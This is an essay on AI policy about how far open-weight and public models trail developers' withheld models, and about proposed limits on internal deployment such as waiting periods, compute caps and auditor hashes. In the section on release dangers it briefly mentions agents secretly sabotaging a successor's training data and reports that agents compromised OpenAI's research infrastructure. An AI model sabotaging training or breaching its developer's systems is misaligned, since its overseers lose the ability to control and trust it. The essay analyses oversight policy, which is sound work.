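Open-weight models are the most dependable substitute for a withheld model, since their makers cannot withdraw copies that others have already downloaded. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far they trail public models that are closed, meaning that customers can use them only through the developer or a partner. It takes an open-weight model's score on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, and finds the day when a public closed model first reached that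 score.

Other estimates use the same idea with different measures. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to compare the length of tasks that models can complete, while Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index.

*How far behind are open models?* combines results from 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions. Epoch AI measured cybersecurity separately in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

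| Comparison | How far the best open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| Raschka, Progress Index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, Capabilities Index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of task, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
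| Epoch AI, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The measured lag depends on the date of the comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The choice of test matters even more. The gap is about twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, which developers can tune a model to or accidentally include in its training data. Private benchmarks are probably the better guide to how useful an open-weight model is for research, because a new research problem won't be in the training data either.

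All of these comparisons leave out withheld models, so they understate the distance to the true frontier. For example, Amazon released the weights of Ergo, which matched Claude Fable 5's score, 175 days after Fable 5 came out. But Anthropic's staff had wide access to an early version of Mythos Preview 280 days before Ergo's release. Ergo was more than nine months behind if that version was already as good as Fable 5, and between about six and nine months behind if it was weaker.

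Safeguards can hide part of the gap too. Mozilla notes that Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 as customers receive it, with a weaker model answering some requests. Anthropic's researchers may have a version without those substitutions. In the Redwood Research post *How useful is the information you get*, Buck points out that open-weight developers probably trained their models on stronger models' answers. If so, their own methods are further behind than their scores indicate.

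The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks the best closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as models 4.4 months behind them. In November, METR put the doubling time for public models at about 3.6 months on its newer tasks. At that pace, the same lag means tasks 2.3 times as long.

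The two doubling times for closed models also lead to different forecasts. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models double every 3.9 months. At that rate, they would catch up with closed models in about eleven months if closed models double every 5.5 months, but would fall slightly further behind if closed models double every 3.6 months.

### How long developers keep models to themselves

Estimates of the delay between internal use and release start from different events. Buck counts about seven months from the end of GPT-4's pretraining to its release, and ten months from the earliest reports of the project behind o1 to o1's release. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a remark by Anthropic's chief executive about when training took place fits a delay of anywhere from two to nine months. A model that has only finished pretraining is not yet much use to researchers, so these figures probably overstate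 the head start.

The head starts of 2026 seem shorter, at fifteen weeks for the Mythos class and "weeks" for Astra, but they are measured from different starting points, so the trend is uncertain. Buck attributes the change to competition, which would probably now keep OpenAI from leaving a leading model unreleased for seven months.

A shorter delay can cover as much progress as a longer one if progress is faster. At twice the old pace, fifteen weeks bring about as much progress as seven months would at the old pace, and seven months is roughly the whole of GPT-4's delay.

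Buck expects the delays to lengthen again if one company pulls ahead, because a secure leader would feel less pressure to release. In August 2026, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, thought releases were already slowing, according to *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. He also thought the growing gap between public and internal models made it harder for open-weight developers to catch up. Within about two weeks, however, Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and OpenAI had announced Astra.

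Governments can also lengthen a delay. *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that the US government restricted the release of GPT-5.6, in addition to its order on Fable 5. Unless such restrictions also cover the developer's own staff, they give it exclusive use that it did not choose.

In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 of the AI researchers interviewed gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only 20% expected public release. Those who expected release pointed to the pressure to earn money and to a culture of boasting about new capabilities.

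### Several leaders at once

When one company has a withheld model, at least one rival usually has one too. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that Anthropic apparently used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 internally before releasing them, and that OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November 2026 both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than any they sold. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician had used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and one of OpenAI's had helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

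OpenAI's best substitute for Anthropic's withheld model is its own withheld model. The difference d between the two may be close to zero, and it changes sign whenever the company that is behind trains a better model than its rival's.

A released model can match a rival's withheld one. *How good is Mythos?* argues that GPT-5.5 tied with Mythos Preview on every cybersecurity evaluation that both had taken, including the UK AI Security Institute's broad challenges. Some observers, however, think GPT-5.5 matched it only on narrow tasks. These evaluations measure hacking, the skill that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview, but models that are equally good at hacking may differ as research tools.

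In Epoch AI's public list of record scores for models without reasoning training, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind traded first place five times between February and October 2024. The margins were often only about a point.

The lead changed hands again in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on 28 October, when only selected users had access to it (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026). Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's next model third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). On 3 December, Fable 5.2 led the public closed models in Raschka's comparison.

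These rankings are hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic has pulled far ahead. If the two companies had started level, a year at double Google's pace would have put Anthropic about 15 points ahead on AECI. Instead, Google briefly took first place. Anthropic's withheld models do not seem to explain the shortfall, since Model 4 was only about four points above Opus 5.5. Anthropic may have started behind Google, Google may have sped up more than its own index showed, or METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration may be too high.

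Ideas probably also spread faster among the leaders than they reach outsiders. Buck says that some AI companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors, and that he often hears gossip about one company from friends at another. Suppose, again for illustration, that one leader would gain 0.3 months on another each month without copying, but the slower one closes 15% of the gap each month by copying. The gap settles at two months. An equally slow outsider that closes only 5% of its gap each month ends up six months behind.

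Exclusive use may therefore help a group of leading companies pull ahead of everyone else without helping any of them pull ahead of the others. One member's lead over the rest of the group would compound only if k exceeded its rivals' higher copying rate, which is 0.15 in this example instead of 0.05.

### Training on a rival's answers

A follower can copy faster through distillation. It sends the stronger model many questions and keeps the answers that pass a check, such as having the right final result in mathematics. It then trains its own model to produce similar answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. In the two-developer example, distillation raises c, but only once the follower can get answers from the leader's model.

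How much ability a model gains from training on a stronger model's answers depends partly on its own size. Epoch AI reports results for smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family that were trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%. The Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, the one with 7 billion scored 55.5%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, which is closest to the size of the largest Qwen model here.

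None of these models overtook R1. A follower that relies on distillation mostly approaches the level of the model it can query, while the leader's staff already have a better one. If Opus 5.5 is the best model a follower can query and Anthropic's researchers use Model 4, even perfect distillation would leave the follower about four points behind.

A leader can keep that gap wider by selling a smaller model distilled from its best one. An interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* predicted this, partly because releasing the larger model "risks distillation". Customers might not lose much, since Epoch AI reports that people preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. However, OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

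Developers also limit what a follower can learn from each answer. OpenAI hides the full text in which its reasoning models work through a problem, called the chain of thought, because competitors could train on it. Buck also notes that companies increasingly sell finished products, such as coding agents and research assistants, in which outsiders cannot be sure what the underlying model is doing.

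Screening for distillation, as Anthropic does on Fable 5, is difficult because a question that a follower sends to collect training data can look just like a customer's. The developer has to notice patterns across many requests, and the follower can spread those requests over many accounts.

Little evidence so far suggests that these measures have slowed Moonshot, the best open-weight developer. Its Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the closed models when its weights came out in July, and K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind in November, even though Fable 5 had launched with its classifiers in June. But two releases are too few to establish a trend, and Moonshot may have relied less on distillation for the later model.

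### The same model with fewer chips

Two companies with the same model can get very different amounts of research out of it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. A large AI company can easily find that many, but a university group may not be able to. The paper therefore proposes recording when a particular kind of user can run a model, as well as when its developer announces it, offers access and publishes the weights.

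For a rival company, the harder part is running the model at scale. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, the forecaster Peter Wildeford estimated that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as members of the public do. The gap is far smaller for a well-funded rival, but it still has to pay the leader's prices. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at those prices. A rival that bought as much for each of 500 researchers would spend $1.2 million every working day, while OpenAI pays only the cost of running the models.

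Suppose agents did all the research labour, and a rival had the leader's exact model but could run only half as many copies. With equal compute for experiments, the leader's research would be about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.55) under Greenblatt's formula. That exceeds the roughly 20% advantage estimated for Model 4 over Opus 5.5. The effect is smaller today because people still do much of the work, but Epoch AI expects it to grow over the next few years. It thinks the effect could widen the capability gap even if the ratio between companies' computing power stays the same. The leader would keep this part of its advantage even if it released every model on the day its own staff received it.

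## Proposed limits on developers' own use

Most AI regulation applies when a company releases a model, which leaves the company's own researchers free to use it beforehand. A stricter release rule can extend this exclusive use. If a government makes a company test a model for three more months before selling it, the company's researchers can keep using the model while customers and competitors wait. At Anthropic's recent rate of about 29 points a year on its capability index, each month of delay puts its researchers another 2.4 points ahead of the public. If each point makes research 5% faster, a month's delay adds about 12% to their speed advantage over anyone who relies on public models.

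A company loses sales while it withholds a model, and a rival with an equally good withheld model is no worse off. Even so, Kwon and Casper argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that the public has a stake in internal use because that use is "upstream" of release. How researchers use a company's internal models helps determine which models the public gets later, and when.

### What existing law covers

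Kwon and Casper examined the law as of January 2026. The EU's AI Act comes with a code of practice that describes how signatories can comply. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, have almost identical provisions on internal use. All three laws impose some duties on developers before they release a model.

| Law | Duties before release | Duties at release |
|---|---|---|
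| EU AI Act and code of practice | Risk assessment throughout the model's life, a general safety framework, reports of serious incidents | Detailed report on the model, with test results |
| California, SB 53 | Published safety framework that covers internal use, confidential risk summaries every quarter, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Public transparency report |
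| New York, RAISE Act | The same framework and summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, registration of the developer | Public transparency report |

These duties mostly require a developer to assess and describe risks. None of them limits how soon or how heavily the developer may use its own model for research. A quarterly summary can also arrive too late to be useful. OpenAI's staff had Astra for only "weeks" before its release, a period that could begin and end between two summaries.

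The two state laws require developers to review their risk assessments when they decide to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively". Giving staff wide access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in February, would presumably count. Having a small team use a model to design the next one might not, although that could increase the developer's lead more.

The EU AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which seems to include internal research tools. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think that speeding up commercial model development should not qualify. The Act is less clear about the model inside such a tool. Its main text mentions general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market, but an explanatory recital treats a model as on the market once its developer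 builds it into a system in service. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most internal models, but they expect regulators to see mainly the general framework for these models rather than the detailed report.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, would let US officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so its ban on non-compliant deployment would not apply to a model used only internally. Officials would also have to know the model existed before they could ask about it.

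The US government restricted internal use in June 2026, when its order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also cut off Anthropic's foreign employees. The order limited who could use the models, not what they could use them for. The White House has since issued an Accord on Super Intelligence. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, says the accord advocates steps similar to Anthropic's practice of giving outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has.

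### A wait between one model and the next

Amodei proposes legislation that would let governments block a risky internal deployment as well as a release. It would also require developers to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. The proposal most relevant to a developer's lead is a waiting period, quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could later make the wait much longer.

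Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of such a limit as an experiment. It applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" and bars only research meant to make future models more capable.

Patel supports the waiting period but wants the public to have the model while its developer waits. According to AdamYedidia's summary of the proposal, the waiting period would start only at release. The table illustrates the difference using Claude Mythos Preview and its public successor, Fable 5. It treats 24 February, when Anthropic's staff got wide access to Mythos Preview, as the end of training, and assumes that Fable 5 would still have come out on 9 June.

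| Rule | First day of use for AI research | Head start over the public |
|---|---|---|
| No waiting period | 24 February | 105 days |
| Anthropic's 14 days | 10 March | 91 days |
| 60 days | 25 April | 45 days |
| 90 days | 25 May | 15 days |
| Patel's 90 days after release | 7 September | None |

The assumption about Fable 5's release favors Amodei's rule, because a company that had to wait 90 days could also postpone the release by 90 days and keep the same head start. Under Patel's rule, a company that delayed the release would delay its own research by the same amount. This would counter the incentive to withhold models, which Patel predicts will grow.

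But Patel's amendment would allow the public model to refuse frontier AI research, as Fable 5 already does for some tasks. After 90 days, the developer could use the unrestricted model to build its successor, while rivals could use only the restricted one. Outsiders could therefore see what the model can do, but competitors would not have an equal research tool.

The effect on the lead also depends on which developers have to wait. If the rule covers only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's does, a follower whose new model matches the leader's old one can use it immediately. The leader would do part of its research with its old model while the follower used its best, so the gap would narrow. If each developer had to wait whenever its new model beat its previous one, both would slow down and the lead might hardly change.

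### How much time a wait would gain

A developer that has to wait 60 days before using a new model for research loses less than 60 days of progress, because it can continue with its previous model. If each new model makes research 1.2 times as fast as the last, researchers using the old model for 60 days do the work that would have taken 50 days with the new one, so they lose 10 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 60 days would then delay progress by 60 days in total, and six waits of 14 days would delay it by two weeks. Häggström considers the 14-day pledge hopelessly inadequate.

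Detailed simulations give longer delays, perhaps because in them each new model helps by more than a fifth. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. For earlier milestones, Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day rule, if it took effect in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

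Both estimates come from models built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland stresses that the numbers are very uncertain. Still, both fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped to gain by pacing AI development. Lifland supports the wait but recommends a longer one.

### Limits on computing power and training

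Lifland would rather cap the computing power a company may use for AI research and development. A cap would limit experiments regardless of which model designs them. Under Greenblatt's formula, halving research compute without changing research labour would cut research speed by about 27%. If compute contributed as much to Anthropic's acceleration as Tadepalli argues, a cap would also stop a company from buying more chips to make better use of its AI researchers.

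A cap would probably slow research more reliably than it would narrow a developer's lead. If every developer had the same limit on chips, the richest could no longer get ahead by running more experiments, but having a better withheld model would still help. Differences between models would then account for more of the remaining gap.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limiting the new model itself by its perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Developers would agree not to train a model below a certain perplexity until they were better able to understand and monitor AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would help, but less than other proposals. They point out that a developer could train an extremely capable model that never used the letter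 Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so might be allowed. Pachocki notes that perplexity doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. Under the limit, a developer could also keep using a withheld model it had already trained.

### Public tracking and outside assessors

Some proposals would give outsiders the information they need to decide whether to slow research, without slowing it directly. OpenAI supports a legal requirement for developers, including itself, to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. It has voluntarily published two reports on its own progress, and the second, in November, included a capability index. A legal requirement would be more useful if it specified common measures, since each company can now choose the figures that suit it.

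Assessors inside the company can check such figures against private data but may not be able to share their findings. Anthropic redacted much of METR's October assessment, and on 27 November a British parliamentary committee asked for the full version. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, again because the missing information could speed up other developers.

The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something did not justify keeping it from a committee that scrutinises AI. The danger of helping rivals is much smaller if only the committee reads the report, though it grows with each person who has a copy. Kwon and Casper point out that banking, nuclear and pharmaceutical regulators already handle commercial secrets in confidence.

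Reliable measurement matters especially for rules that depend on the pace of research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold acceleration in research. Such a threshold covers acceleration from every source, so a company cannot avoid it by switching models. But it applies only after research has sped up, and the company itself judges whether it has reached that point. METR questioned Anthropic's judgement on this after the company's August report.

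In December, White told the committee that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, including that its models were improving at "around twice the rate" of the period before October 2025. METR's figure and Anthropic's have different baselines, so this does not settle whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. A law with a similar threshold would need to specify the baseline and have someone other than the developer do the measuring.

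### Is release more dangerous than internal use?

One objection to Patel's amendment is that some models are too dangerous to release. A persistent user might get past the safeguards and obtain help with a biological weapon, and nobody could take back what that user had learned. Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly think their best internal models are already too dangerous for the public.

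Patel replies that a model too unsafe for the public is also too unsafe to build its successor. He thinks the problems a company must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before trusting a model with AI research. If a company's monitors can't catch the model helping someone make a weapon, the company can't trust them to catch a group of agents secretly sabotaging the next model's training data. He would still give companies time to build safeguards before release.

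This reply is convincing about models that act against their developer's wishes. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, so keeping a model away from customers does not make it safe. The reply is weaker where the danger comes from the user. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because outsiders could have used it to break into computers. An obedient model could be safe with a trusted research team but dangerous in the hands of a criminal. Stronger safeguards on the public version, which Anthropic tried with Fable 5, might solve this. Until they work, Patel's rule would stop a company from using a model for research even if only outsiders would misuse it.

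### Rivals who don't wait

A waiting period imposed by one country would not bind developers elsewhere. Patel's version could even favour them, since a foreign company could use a released model for research from the first day while the model's developer waited three months. He therefore suggests that public models might refuse to help with frontier AI research.

Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He supports export controls to keep the US ahead of China. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also argues the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

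The measured gaps give him some support. The best open-weight model is Chinese, and estimates put open-weight models about three to ten months behind the public closed ones. A two-month delay would be shorter than any of these gaps, but a five-month delay would exceed the smaller ones. Chinese developers also copy American models and methods, so a slower leader would give them less to copy.

Lifland accepts the logic but draws a different conclusion. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far more than the US lead allows. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If that failed, he would have the US continue as slowly as it could without losing. On this view, a 90-day wait is worth having, but without an international agreement it is too short to make superintelligence safe.

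### Checking what a model is used for

A release is public, but employees use an internal model out of sight and for many purposes at once. Anthropic's pledge bans research on capabilities, yet an engineer might use the new model to fix the software that runs every experiment. People could disagree about whether that counts as capabilities research, and an inspector would have trouble detecting it.

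annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a rule with fewer such borderline cases. It would ban all internal use except safety testing until a fixed number of days after the developer had filed a hash of the model with an auditor. A hash is a short code calculated from the model's exact weights, and changing the weights changes the code. The auditor could later confirm that the model in use was the one the developer had filed, without receiving the weights. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The developer could continue training the model in the meantime.

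The hash would prove when the developer filed a model, but it would not reveal unfiled copies. An auditor would need a whistleblower or access to the company's systems to find those. Kwon and Casper emphasize that regulators cannot independently tell which internal models exist.

A developer might also avoid the wait by improving its model in small steps, none large enough to count as a new model. If a rule applied only to jumps of five points or more and compared each version with the one before it, ten one-point improvements would never trigger it. annawang would compare each version with the last model that had completed its wait, so the fifth improvement would trigger the rule. Someone would still have to decide how many points counted as substantial, and the tests would have to be good enough to detect an improvement of that size.

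### What happened when OpenAI restricted Astra

OpenAI's response to its security problems in the summer of 2026 shows how a developer reacts when it can't freely use one model. OpenAI shut down part of its training system on 20 July, then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work to the new security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes great cost and delays to frontier research. As of 18 August, the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold.

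The new restrictions of 7 August applied specifically to Astra. Over the following week, chip use fell by 59.2% for Astra-class experiments and rose by 17.2% for other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra's share of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analyzed fell from about a quarter to about a tenth. Total chip use in those workloads fell by only about 2%.

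OpenAI takes this as a sign that researchers substituted other models for Astra, and anecdotal reports from its staff support this. But the figures cover only one week of reinforcement learning, and they measure chip use rather than research progress. Researchers had presumably been using those chips for Astra because they expected to learn more that way, so they must have lost something by switching. OpenAI was also restricting experiments on Astra, which differs somewhat from stopping researchers from using it as a tool.

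A rule restricting one model would probably shift much of a developer's research to its next-best model instead of stopping it. The slowdown would depend on how much worse that model was. With a gap of a few points, as between Anthropic's Model 4 and Opus 5.5, it would be modest. A government that wanted a larger effect would have to restrict every model above some level of capability, or limit the total computing power available for research.
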